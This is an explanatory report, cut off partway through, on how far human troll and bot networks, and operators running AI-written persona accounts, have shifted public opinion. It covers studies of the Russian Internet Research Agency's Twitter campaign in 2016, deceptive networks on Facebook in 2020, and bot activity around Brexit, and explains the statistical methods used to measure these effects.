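# How much large numbers of automated personas can shift public opinion, judged by past influence operations

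## What are automated personas, and how is a shift in opinion measured?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. Governments and political parties run them, and marketing firms sell them as a service. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines them as covert or deceptive efforts, whether the message is true or false. By its count, Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred such operations since 2016, from dozens of countries. That count includes only operations that were found and reported.

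Influence operations usually use personas, which are invented identities behind accounts, each with a name, a history and a voice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, gives the example of an operator who opens a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and uses them all to push the same political view over a week. Nothing visible in the accounts points to the operator.

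Until recently, these personas posted text that a person wrote or a script repeated. Language models, the AI systems that write text on request, can now write the posts and do much of the work of running the accounts. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether such campaigns affect public opinion at all.

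### Trolls, bots and automated personas

In this field, a troll is a person paid to post under one or more personas, and a bot is an account run by software. People often confuse the two words. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, point out that American and British journalists wrote of Russian trolls and Russian bots as if they were the same thing, and that some Polish speakers use either word for any online manipulation. In hybrid accounts, sometimes called cyborgs, a person writes some of the posts and a script handles the rest. Nobody has settled how much automation makes such an account a bot.

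Trolls and bots have different limits. A troll can argue, joke and change the subject, but types at human speed and has to be paid. A bot costs almost nothing per post, but most bots of the 2010s ran on fixed scripts. Gorwa and Guilbeault say these bots posted prepared messages or copied other users in predictable ways, and could not hold a conversation. Large bot networks were also detectable because they repeated the same text across many accounts. Goldstein and colleagues think this is partly why some well-funded state operators went back to personas run by hand.

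An automated persona is one whose posts and replies a language model writes and sends with little human work. The model can word each post differently, so a thousand accounts can make the same point without sharing a sentence. It can also read a stranger's post and answer it. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, traced a network of at least 686 accounts on X whose roughly 130,000 posts were all replies to real users. Models can write in many languages, too. A French advertising agency that Anthropic caught had used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with articles in some 20 languages. With a stored description and a record of earlier posts, a model can also keep up one character for a long time. The operators in OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), probably working from China, posed as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the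 United States, and in an internal report they stressed the need for trustworthy personas with a daily life.

Personas vary widely in how automated they are. The accounts in the network that Linvill and Warren studied never replied to people who answered them. More recent operators have automated more of the work. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising an investigation by The New York Times, groups in China, Iran and Israel used AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without constant prompting) to open fake accounts, fill in the profiles and coordinate the messaging. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes what it calls a swarm, parts of which already exist and parts of which are a forecast. The personas in a swarm have lasting identities and memory, pursue a common goal in different voices, adjust to people's reactions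 as they come in, need little supervision and can work on several platforms.

### From a post to a changed electorate

For a persona's post to change a vote, several things have to happen. The platform has to show the post to a voter, which researchers call exposure, whether or not the voter reads it. The voter has to notice it among everything else in the feed and accept it enough to lean differently. That change then has to last until election day, despite the other side's adverts, the news and the voter's own friends.

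Here is the sequence for an imaginary country of one million voters. All the percentages are made up.

| Step | Share who get through | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| The platform shows them the posts | 20% | 200,000 |
| They notice the posts | 50% | 100,000 |
| They accept the message and switch sides | 4% | 4,000 |
| They still hold the new view on election day | 50% | 2,000 |
| Opposing messages fail to win them back | 75% | 1,500 |

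The campaign's posts reached a fifth of the electorate, and it ended up with 0.15% of it. The shares multiply, so halving any one of them halves the result, and a very low share at one step keeps the result small even if another is high. If the posts reach 2% of voters instead of 20%, the same campaign ends up with 150 people instead of 1,500, however well the model writes. Doubling the number of posts doesn't necessarily help, because the extra ones may appear in the same feeds. Goldstein and colleagues cite research on the 2016 US election in which 80% of the fake news on Twitter went to 1% of users.

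Language models most obviously make writing cheaper, but writing isn't in the table. Cheaper text might increase exposure and better text might increase acceptance, but neither necessarily follows. In a February 2026 report, OpenAI described a single batch of AI-written posts, some of which drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The company concluded that the use of AI had probably not been the deciding factor.

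The table is a simplification, and its estimates can be too high or too low. People whose feeds carry partisan posts often agree with them already, so applying an average acceptance rate to them overestimates how many change their minds. The table can also underestimate the effect, because a voter who changes sides may persuade a friend. A crowd of personas might even sway someone who accepts none of their individual arguments, just by making a view look common. Schroeder and colleagues call this false appearance of agreement synthetic consensus, and much of their warning depends on it.

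### Scale points, standard deviations and votes

Researchers report effects in several units, and readers can easily mistake a small number in one unit for a small number in another. In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher recruits 2,000 people and randomly assigns half to read a thread in which several personas argue for a new bridge. The other half read about gardening. Everyone then rates the bridge from 0 to 100. The gardening group averages 50 and the bridge group 52, so the attitude effect, the change the message caused compared with not receiving it, is two scale points.

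Another study may have used a seven-point scale, on which a two-point shift would be very large. To compare the results, researchers divide each study's effect by its standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the bridge ratings have an SD of 25, the effect is 2 ÷ 25, or 0.08 SD.

Chance also affects the result, since a different 2,000 people would have given slightly different averages. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that are plausible given the data. For the usual 95% interval, the margin on either side of the estimate is about 1.96 × 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 2.2 scale points. The interval around the two-point estimate therefore runs from roughly −0.2 to 4.2, so the thread may have had no effect or twice the estimated effect. With 4,000 people in each group, the same estimate would have an interval of about 0.9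 to 3.1, which excludes zero.

Shifts in votes are harder to measure. Suppose 48% of the gardening group would vote for party B, which wants the bridge, compared with 49% of those who read the thread. That is a difference of one percentage point. It is also a 2% increase in B's support, and campaigns that want to look effective may prefer to report that figure. With 1,000 people per group, the interval around the one-point difference runs from about −3.4 to +5.4. The researcher would need about 19,000 people in each group for the interval around a measured one-point shift to exclude zero. A study can therefore find "no significant effect" without ruling out an effect large enough to decide a close election.

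Scale points also don't convert to votes at a fixed rate. An average rise of two points can mean that everyone's support for the bridge rose by two points, which would change hardly any votes. It can also mean that support rose by fifty points among four people in every hundred and didn't change among the rest.

A shift in vote share is easy to confuse with a shift in the margin. Suppose 100 people vote, 52 for party A and 48 for party B, so A leads by four. If one voter moves from A to B, the count becomes 51 to 49 and the lead falls to two. Vote share has shifted by one point but the margin has shifted by two, because A lost a vote and B gained it. If that voter had stayed at home instead, A would lead by 51 to 48, and the gap would have closed by only one vote. In the imaginary country above, 1,500 people switching from A to B would change the margin by 3,000 votes, or 0.3 points.

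### Counts, comparisons and experiments

Most of what the public hears about influence operations comes from counts of posts, views, likes and shares. These counts can establish that a campaign existed and roughly how far it got. The Breakout Scale, a six-category rating of how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts, serves the same purpose. None of this measures opinion, and a count can mislead even as a measure of reach. By mid-September 2024, the network that Linvill and Warren studied had collected 3,131 likes, about one for every forty posts. Likes alone would suggest that it reached almost nobody, yet a typical post drew several dozen views. If the average was thirty, the network had nearly four million views. We can't tell from these counts how many people saw the replies, how many read them, or how many changed their opinions afterwards.

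Some of the viewers may not be people, either. Gorwa and Guilbeault warned in 2018 that outside researchers could not tell how much fake accounts inflate likes and shares. A client may want only the inflated numbers. Anthropic found a request to one commercial platform for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. Goldstein and colleagues consider clicks and shares an inadequate stand-in for influence. Operators also have reasons to exaggerate their results. Goldstein and colleagues note that intelligence agencies have a history of overstating their operations' achievements for bureaucratic gain.

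Observational studies get closer to the question by comparing the opinions of people who came across a real campaign with those of people who didn't. The best-known examples concern the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online. These studies can capture months of exposure to real posts in people's own feeds, but researchers don't control who sees the posts, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If 60% of the people who saw a troll network's posts favour candidate B, against 45% of everyone else, the posts may have persuaded them, or they may already have liked B and followed the sort of account that shares such posts. Surveying the same people before and after the campaign helps a lot, because researchers can then compare changes in opinion and discount the initial gap. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since people who follow a lot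 of politics tend to see more of the campaign's posts and also more of whatever else might have changed their minds.

A randomised experiment removes that doubt. Chance decides who gets the message, so with enough people the groups are alike on average in everything else, and a difference between them that is too large for luck must come from the message. This is the only one of these methods that settles cause and effect more or less by design. But it is less realistic, because participants who have agreed to read a thread have already passed the first two rows of the table above, exposure and notice. If they are surveyed straight away and nobody argues the other side, the last two rows drop out as well. The result then mostly measures acceptance, and quoting it as the effect of a campaign skips the other four steps.

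Experiments on live platforms would fill some of the gap, but a realistic test of covert personas means deceiving people who never agreed to take part. University of Zurich researchers ran such a test between November 2024 and March 2025, using undisclosed AI accounts to argue with users of a Reddit debating forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, calls it a discontinued field experiment. Comparison groups are also hard to isolate. If personas work by changing what a whole community seems to believe, people in the comparison group, who talk to the same friends and read the same forums, will pick up some of the effect. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to randomise entire communities, which takes far more people.

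### Other things an operation may want

Operators may have aims other than changing minds. Some want to discourage one side's supporters from voting, or to get their own to vote. Others want to draw attention away from an awkward story, and Goldstein and colleagues point out that this doesn't require anyone to believe the posts, so their quality hardly matters. Some operators plant claims in obscure outlets in the hope that a reputable one will repeat them, which brings the subject into the news with a more credible source. Harassment is also common. The people behind the data centre campaign also asked ChatGPT for insulting comments to aim at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but OpenAI reports that its models refused to write personal attacks on him.

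People who know that fake accounts are active may also start to doubt real ones, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome exposure for that reason. A campaign that changed no one's opinion could still have frightened a journalist into silence or left people in a town unsure whether their neighbours' accounts were real. This report mainly covers opinion, and the votes that depend on it, because the claim that personas can sway a public is about what people think.

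## What did exposure to Russian trolls do to Americans' views?

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a St Petersburg company, funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, that had its staff pose as Americans online. Its campaign around the 2016 US presidential election is the most closely studied influence operation. Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, takes the IRA's history from the report of Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference. In 2014 and 2015 the IRA tried to undermine the American electoral system in general. By early 2016 it was supporting Donald Trump and attacking Hillary Clinton. One of its Twitter accounts, claiming to belong to the Tennessee Republican Party, gained more than 150,000 followers, and several Trump campaign officials shared its posts. IRA staff also organised real rallies from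 Russia, and American news outlets quoted their tweets as the opinions of ordinary citizens.

The campaign's reach was large. According to PBS's *AP report Russia posts may have reached 126 million Facebook users*, the IRA's 120 Facebook pages posted about 80,000 times between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook estimated that 29 million people received these posts directly in their feeds, and that as many as 126 million may have seen one. On Twitter, about 32 million Americans may have had an IRA post in their feeds in the eight months before the election. Academic researchers got this rough figure by multiplying the share of surveyed users who had at least one such post in their feeds, 63%, by the number of American adults on the platform, about 51 million.

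The 32 million include anyone who received even one post in eight months. To estimate the campaign's effect on opinion, researchers needed to know how many posts each person received and what their views were before and after.

### Who had the posts in their feeds

The study behind the Twitter figure, led by Gregory Eady and Tom Paskhalis, appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2023. Co-author Joshua Tucker told Hendrix that his group at New York University (NYU) happened to be surveying Twitter users during the 2016 campaign, and realised afterwards that they could search those users' feeds for trolls.

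The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 people who had shared their Twitter account names. It questioned them in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked them after the election whether they had voted and for whom. The researchers listed the accounts each person followed and collected everything those accounts posted or retweeted over eight months, about 1.2 billion posts. They then picked out the posts from accounts on Twitter's list of IRA trolls.

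Most respondents did not need to follow a troll to receive its posts. By election day, 75 to 80% of the troll posts in people's feeds had come through retweets by ordinary accounts.

The top 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of exposures to the posts, and the top 10% accounted for 98%, according to *Exposure to Russian Twitter Campaigns in 2016 Presidential Race Highly Concentrated*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. In October, the average respondent was exposed to about four IRA posts a day. The table shows roughly how those exposures would have been distributed if the eight-month shares also applied to that month.

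| Respondents | Number of people | Share of IRA posts | Posts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 15 | 70% | about 280 a day |
| Next 9% | 135 | 28% | about 12 a day |
| Remaining 90% | 1,346 | 2% | about one every 11 days |

Almost nobody, therefore, saw close to the average of four a day. Some concentration is normal on Twitter because a few people follow many political accounts, but it is usually much lower. The top 1% of respondents received 24% of the posts from national news organisations and 37% of those from politicians.

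Those other sources also posted far more. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the average respondent's feed in October contained 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians, compared with the four from the IRA. These figures cover only Twitter, and respondents could also get news and opinions from television, newspapers and relatives.

Most of the trolls hardly mattered, since just 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in respondents' feeds. Salamanos (2019), in *On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election*, found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 152.5 million tweets from 9.9 million users, where only four of the 822 troll accounts were truly influential. Doubling the number of ordinary, unsuccessful accounts would have added very little to the campaign's reach.

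The people who received the most troll posts were mainly strong Republicans, who had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or Independents did. The researchers found no sign that strong Democrats also received unusually many, as they might have if the IRA had reached left-wing voters who disliked Clinton. Serafino, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign*, sorted Twitter users by the candidate their tweets favoured. Trump supporters made up 28% of all the users in their data but 73% of those who interacted with IRA accounts.

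The trolls wrote for people on the left as well as for Republicans. *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum* describes how they exploited racial and political identities to get into distinct groups of real users across the spectrum. In the NYU sample, though, far fewer of the IRA's posts reached people on the left.

### Changes between April and October

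The researchers measured how much each person's views changed between the surveys, because the people exposed to the most troll posts already leaned towards Trump. Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border, tariffs on China and Trump's call to ban Muslims from entering the US. They also rated their own ideology and placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales. The researchers used the distance between the two placements to measure how polarised each respondent thought the candidates were.

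The researchers related these changes to exposure in two ways. One analysis compared people exposed to at least one troll post with people exposed to none. The other used the logarithm of the number of posts, which treats an increase from 10 posts to 100 as about equal to an increase from 100 to 1,000. This makes sense if each additional post matters less than the one before.

Neither analysis found a meaningful relationship. The estimates averaged about 0.05 SD for issue positions and 0.06 SD for perceived polarisation. Only 6% of the estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. None of those suggested that the trolls had made people see the candidates as further apart.

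The researchers used equivalence tests to find out how large an effect their data could exclude. They chose a limit, say 0.2 SD in either direction, then tested whether the data were incompatible with an effect above +0.2 SD and, separately, with one below −0.2 SD. If both tests succeed, the effect is probably between those limits. In practice, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval fits inside them.

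For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the tests ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD, which is five points on a 0 to 100 scale if answers have an SD of 25 points. So the trolls probably did not greatly change the opinions of the people they reached. But the tests could easily have missed an effect as small as that of the imaginary bridge thread in the previous section, which shifted opinion by two points, or 0.08 SD.

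For votes, the researchers compared each person's preference between Trump and Clinton in April with their preference in October and with the vote they reported after the election. A third, broader measure also counted people who left their first choice for a minor party or stayed at home, because the IRA may have been content to discourage Clinton's supporters.

All three estimates were close to zero, and all leaned slightly towards Clinton. For the vote itself, the troll posts lowered Trump's share by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

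### How large an effect could the study have missed?

Three quarters of a point is about as much as a political advert might achieve. The researchers cite experiments, covered in a later section, in which online adverts or campaign videos changed vote choice by about 0.7 points. The interval includes that figure, so the IRA's posts could have worked as well as ordinary advertising, but the study rules out the possibility that they swung several per cent of Twitter users' votes.

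The researchers also compared their upper limit with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. He won Michigan and Pennsylvania by less, although the researchers call Wisconsin his closest victory. Wisconsin is still a sensible test, because Clinton needed all three states to become president.

The comparison also mixes two measures. The 0.78 is a change in Trump's share of the vote, whereas the 0.77 is his lead over Clinton in Wisconsin. If the extra votes came from Clinton, a 0.78-point gain in share would widen his lead by 1.56 points, about twice his Wisconsin margin.

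On the other hand, everyone in the study used Twitter, and only about 21% of American adults did. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as other people, and the posts didn't sway anyone else, such as users' friends, a gain of 0.78 points among users becomes about 0.16 points in the whole electorate. That would have widened Trump's lead by about 0.33 points, less than half his winning margin in Wisconsin. If those assumptions hold and Wisconsin was typical, the Twitter posts alone probably didn't decide the election.

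Averages can also hide larger effects in small groups. In a sample of 1,496 people, 0.78 points is about a dozen voters. If they all came from the tenth of respondents who received nearly all the posts, the campaign would have changed the votes of about 8% of that group. The study can't easily distinguish this from no effect. But a shift that large is unlikely, because so many of these people were strong Republicans who already supported Trump.

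This overlap between party and exposure makes the result harder to interpret. The question had only two answers, so a person who preferred Trump in April could only stay with him or switch away. If most people with troll posts in their feeds already preferred him, the posts could win him few new supporters among them, and a simple comparison of changes would be biased against finding a gain for Trump. The researchers also ran an analysis that accounted for each person's initial preference, and the result was much the same. But no adjustment can show how undecided voters would have responded to hundreds of troll posts when hardly any of them received that many. The researchers acknowledge that the relationship might well have been different if the posts had gone to different users.

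Exposure to the posts was also not random, because people chose which accounts to follow and the IRA chose whom to target. This could have hidden a real effect only if the people who received many troll posts were moving away from Trump for some other reason during the campaign. That is possible, but it would be a little surprising among strong Republicans, since most of the party was rallying behind its nominee that year.

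The researchers also couldn't tell which posts anyone read. Tucker gave Hendrix the example of two users, one who follows ten accounts and looks at Twitter every day and another who follows 10,000 and looks once a month. The second has far more potential exposures but sees almost nothing in the feed, while the first sees nearly everything. Errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is. Tucker argues that people differed so much in exposure that the measure must still have separated those who saw many troll posts from those who saw almost none. That seems fair when comparing the top 1% with the bottom 90%, but it is less convincing for the people in between.

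The study covered the text of posts on one platform. It couldn't measure the effect of images and videos, or of tweets that people saw quoted in a newspaper or copied to Facebook. It also did not cover the Democratic emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked. Eady and Paskhalis add that the public's belief in Russian interference may also have had consequences, which the next section covers.

Tucker had expected a result like this. In Lawfare's *The Limited Room for Russian Troll Influence in 2016*, written before the 2020 election, he argued that most Americans had chosen a side before the campaign began and that troll posts made up a tiny fraction of what they saw. He thought the IRA might have changed a few people's votes, but doubted that it had changed thousands, let alone the tens of thousands needed in particular states. The study supports his argument about exposure very strongly,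 but his argument about votes less strongly, because tens of thousands of votes is still a very small percentage in a close election.

### Americans who interacted with trolls in 2017

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) preceded the NYU study. It used a survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They were interviewed twice, in October and November 2017, a year after the election, as part of an experiment on something else. Twitter then gave the researchers the identities of 4,256 IRA accounts, so they could find the respondents who had come into contact with a troll between the two interviews.

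Contact included liking or retweeting a troll's post, following a troll, and having a friend who mentioned one. This is a narrower group than everyone who had a troll post somewhere in their feed. Over the whole period covered by Twitter's data, 19% of the respondents had some contact of this kind, and 11% had engaged with a troll directly.

The researchers measured six outcomes, chosen because the IRA seemed to want Americans to dislike each other as well as to vote a certain way. Respondents rated the opposing party from 0 to 100 and said whether they would be unhappy to have one of its supporters as a colleague or family member. They also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative and answered ten questions about policy. The researchers then counted the political accounts each person followed and measured what share belonged to the person's own side.

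The researchers found no significant effect on any of the six measures. They also did not find that trolls had affected some kinds of people, such as those with little interest in the news, more than others. But only 44 people had their first contact with a troll between the interviews, and the researchers compared them with 1,106 who had none. In a simple comparison of groups that size, the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations either way. If the change in people's ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 25 points, that margin would be 7.5 points on the 100-point scale, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

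Because the group was small and the period short, Bail and colleagues also used older and newer answers from the same respondents, covering February 2016 to April 2018 and thus the presidential campaign. This gave them 213 people who had come into contact with trolls, and let them look separately at those who had done so at least two or three times. They again found no effect. The margin of error in a simple comparison falls to about 0.15 SD, which makes this test more useful than the main one in some respects. But the only measure available for the whole period was respondents' five-point rating of their own ideology. Few people stop calling themselves conservative because of some tweets, and someone can decide not to vote without changing ideology.

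Bail and colleagues could not count a troll's post if it reached someone through a friend's retweet, because Twitter had deleted those retweets along with the originals. In the NYU data, retweets were the main way that troll posts reached people, so some of the 1,106 people in Bail and colleagues' comparison group had probably seen troll posts too. That would make any effect harder to find, though a check they ran suggested the missing retweets made little difference. The NYU researchers didn't have this problem because they had collected their data before Twitter deleted anything.

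By late 2017, the number of trolls active on a typical day had also fallen from about 300 to 100, after Twitter suspended many of the accounts early that year. Even people who interacted with trolls did so rarely, with trolls accounting for an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

The people most likely to interact with trolls mainly followed accounts from their own side and were strongly interested in politics. Christopher Bail and colleagues conclude that the trolls may have failed to polarise Americans because they mostly interacted with people who were already polarised. Bail told PsyPost, in *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization* (2019), that his team could not draw conclusions about the 2016 election from the results and had not studied trust or news coverage. The sample also left out independents, who might have been easier to persuade.

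*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* objects that estimates of the trolls' effect may be skewed by who came into contact with them. If the IRA mostly reached committed partisans, comparing them with everyone else mixes the effect of the posts with the partisans' reluctance to change their views. The paper also cites other researchers who found that users tweeted at a different rate and in a different tone after IRA accounts contacted them. Those researchers describe their finding as a correlation. It also concerns behaviour on Twitter, so it could be true even if nobody's political views changed.

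### Trolls that Twitter may have missed

Both studies relied on Twitter's list of IRA accounts. If Twitter missed many similar accounts, some people in the comparison groups had also read propaganda, and the true effect could be larger than the estimates.

Serafino and colleagues looked for such accounts among 11 million users who tweeted about the election between June and November 2016. Twitter had since suspended about 8% of them. Among the suspended accounts, the researchers found a set that shared much the same kind of news as the IRA's accounts and outnumbered them by about 60 to one.

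They then used Granger causality to test whether these accounts influenced other users. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if adding its past to the other's past improves predictions of the other's future. For example, the test would be positive if undecided users regularly retweeted more the day after a burst of tweets from the suspended accounts, and their own earlier activity didn't already predict the increase. It was positive for undecided users and for weak supporters of the candidates.

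This evidence is about the order of events, which can mislead. Both groups may have reacted to the same television debate, with the suspended accounts reacting faster. Users counted as "undecided" if they posted equally many tweets in favour of each candidate, even if they knew how they would vote. The researchers checked which accounts were suspended in October 2023, seven years after the election. Twitter could have removed them for many reasons in the meantime, and many may have belonged to real, very angry Americans.

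Even so, the finding makes it less likely that the IRA was responsible for all the manipulation on Twitter in 2016. The NYU study estimates the added effect of one known group of trolls on a platform that may have had many other deceptive accounts. It can't show what would have happened without any deceptive accounts.

### Facebook in 2020, and other countries

No study has linked people's 2016 Facebook feeds to their opinions the way the NYU team did for Twitter. Researchers had much better data on exposure for the 2020 election. For *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to study 49 networks of deceptive accounts that the company had identified. Only 13 had political or other strategic aims. The other 36, mostly from the Balkans and South Asia, used politics to make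 money.

*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* measured exposure using Meta's records of what appeared on people's screens, rather than inferring it from the accounts they followed. Its supplement defines a view on Facebook as more than 250 milliseconds on the visible part of the screen. Even a view that short is better evidence of exposure than following an account.

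Over about eight months, at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, or 15% of its active users in the country, saw something from one of the networks. Three networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached on the two platforms, and they relied heavily on real users to reshare their posts. One was run by Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA.

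As on Twitter, a small group saw most of the material, with the top 1% of Facebook users accounting for 55% of the views. The networks collected about 175 million views, and Facebook had about 250 million adult users in the United States, so people in the top 1% averaged roughly 38 views each, or little more than one a week. The Twitter estimate for the heaviest recipients was much higher, at 280 posts a day. The platforms and campaigns differ, but part of the gap probably arises because the Twitter estimate counts posts that people could have seen instead of posts that they did.

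Among study participants who saw any content from the networks in the six weeks before the election, that content made up 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. The audience was again older and more conservative than average. Appel and colleagues confirm, with better measurements, that deceptive accounts reached many people a few times and a small minority more often. On Instagram, the networks reached only 2% of users, so the top 1% almost inevitably accounted for nearly all the views.

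Evidence from other countries is more limited. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) traces suspected foreign trolls in the comments on South Korean news over nearly two decades. New suspected troll accounts became more common around elections, and comments expressing moral condemnation gained more visibility than comments praising a foreign state's agenda. The study did not measure what Korean readers thought afterwards.

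Foreign propaganda can change opinions under some conditions, so the results for text may not apply everywhere. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok shapes American views of China, cites both the null result from Twitter and experiments in which people who watched videos from Chinese state media became much more favourable to China. Most Americans know far less about China than about Trump and Clinton, which probably makes it easier for a video to change their minds. The people in those experiments had also watched the videos, whereas 90% of the Twitter users in the NYU study had almost no troll posts in their feeds.

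## Is there evidence that earlier campaigns did have effects?

The surveys of Twitter users found no sign that Russian trolls changed anyone's opinions, but they could not measure what people heard from friends, saw on Facebook or read in posts from trolls that Twitter never identified. Three studies tried to measure these wider effects by comparing online activity with national votes, opinion polls and betting odds. All three estimated effects large enough to matter in a close election.

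### Bots in the Brexit referendum and the US election

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, studied bots in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and in that year's US presidential election. They collected about 2.7 million tweets that took a side on Brexit and 7.2 million that favoured Trump or Clinton. They had no list of bots, so they looked for accounts that behaved unlike people. They counted an account as a bot if, on more than half its days, it did at least one of three things: posted about ten tweets or more, posted at least five between midnight and 6 a.m., or repeated the same message three times. By this test, bots were about 0.2% of the accounts in each campaign, but they posted 12% of the Brexit tweets and 8% of the US election tweets.

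During England's European Championship match against Russia on 11 June 2016, people tweeted much less about Brexit, while the accounts classed as bots tweeted as usual. This gives some support to the method. Still, the rules could also mistake a person who tweets about Brexit day and night for a bot.

The researchers divided each campaign into ten-minute intervals and checked whether people tweeted more when bots did. For each extra tweet from a pro-Leave bot, Leave supporters posted about two more, and the increase disappeared within a few hours. Remain supporters posted about 0.7 more tweets for each extra one from a pro-Remain bot. People hardly responded to bots from the other side.

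This is evidence of the bots' influence only if the bots acted first. The researchers assumed that people could respond to bots within the same ten minutes, but that bots did not respond to people that fast. This is doubtful for bots that retweet. One bot in the paper's appendix averaged more than 200 tweets a day, and all of its tweets in the sample are retweets. If a slogan takes off among Trump supporters, a bot like that will retweet more because they are tweeting more. People and bots could also have been responding to the same event, as with the suspended accounts in the previous section. The researchers adjusted for the number of news stories being published, and the results barely changed, but people tweet about a televised debate before anyone has written a story about it.

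Even if the bots did make people tweet more, most of those people already agreed with the bots. Among people who had posted at least 20 original tweets, the researchers counted someone as switching sides if they posted in favour of one side, retweeted a bot from the other, and then posted in favour of the bot's side. About 10% did so at least once in the Brexit sample, and about 6% in the American one. But the paper has no comparable figure for people who switched without retweeting a bot. The researchers also judged each tweet's side by its hashtags and keywords, so a sarcastic tweet could count as a switch.

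The researchers estimated the effect on votes separately. They first simulated what people would have tweeted on the day before the referendum if there had been no bots. Leave's share of their tweets would have been 60.69% instead of 62.76%, a difference of 2.07 points. They then compared British regions and found that each extra point in Leave's share of tweets was associated with about 0.54 extra points in its share of the vote. Multiplying 2.07 by 0.54 gives their estimate of 1.12 points.

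Comparing regions can't show that tweets win votes. Places with more Leave voters produce more Leave tweets, so the two shares would rise together even if the tweets persuaded nobody. The estimate is also very imprecise because there were only 12 regions. The chart in the appendix gives 0.51 instead of 0.54, with a standard error of 0.50. That uncertainty alone puts the effect on the vote anywhere from about −1 to +3 points. Leave won 51.9% of the vote, so it would still have won without the 1.12 points.

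For the US, the same method suggests that bots shifted the vote 3.62 points towards Clinton. Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) criticised an earlier version of this estimate for using only tweets from the day before the election, when pro-Clinton traffic had just surged. Gorodnichenko and colleagues write that the link between tweets and votes is not causal and does not measure persuasion.

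### Troll retweets and Trump's polls

*Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck et al., 2019) compared opinion polls during 2016 with the number of retweets and likes that the IRA's tweets received. When retweets rose, Trump's poll numbers tended to rise about a week later. Every 25,000 extra retweets predicted an increase of about one per cent. According to The Washington Post, that is only about ten more retweets a week for each IRA tweet. The polls did not predict later retweets, which is evidence against the idea that the IRA's accounts became more popular whenever Trump did.

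In an article about the study, Ruck writes that troll activity predicted Trump's polls better than Trump's own Twitter activity did, and that the result held after adjusting for the popularity of his account. But Clinton's polls did not change, although the IRA had designed much of its material to discredit her. Ruck suggests that the trolls were mainly reaching conservatives who wouldn't have voted for her anyway.

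Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) offers a more ordinary explanation, that Trump was gaining support among Republicans as the election approached while pro-Trump tweets were getting more attention. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) defends the study as stricter than an ordinary correlation because it tested which change came first. But it notes that this is a test of prediction, and that national figures can't show whether the people polled had seen any IRA tweets.

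The one-week delay could easily have arisen without the trolls persuading anyone. Suppose Trump wins a primary on a Tuesday. His supporters celebrate that night by retweeting many posts, including some from trolls. Pollsters then need several days to interview people and publish the results, and polling averages include older surveys, so his gain appears in the averages about a week later. The retweets would therefore predict the polls, but not the other way around.

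The estimate is also too large to be plausible as an effect of the tweets alone. About 137 million Americans voted in 2016, so if "one per cent" means one percentage point, it represents about 1.4 million people, or 55 new Trump supporters for every retweet. Most people's retweets appear in a few hundred feeds at most, and many followers of someone who retweets pro-Trump posts already support Trump. Ruck's team points out that the tweets were part of a larger campaign on several platforms, so the retweets may be a rough measure of everything the IRA was doing. But they may equally measure how excited Trump's supporters were that week.

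A similar objection applies to the finding, mentioned in the previous section, that people tweeted differently after IRA accounts contacted them. *Analyzing Twitter Users’ Behavior Before and After Contact* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2020) covers the year after the first contact, but trolls may have picked people who were just getting drawn into political arguments and whose tweeting would have changed anyway.

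### Russian holidays and American betting odds

IRA trolls worked in shifts, and many of them apparently took Russian public holidays off. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Alana Vogel, 2022) uses this as a natural experiment, in which circumstances roughly stand in for random assignment. The trolls' English-language tweets fell by 35% on holidays such as Victory Day, 9 May, which most Americans have no reason to notice. If the Republicans' chances also fell on those days, the drop in trolling might be the reason.

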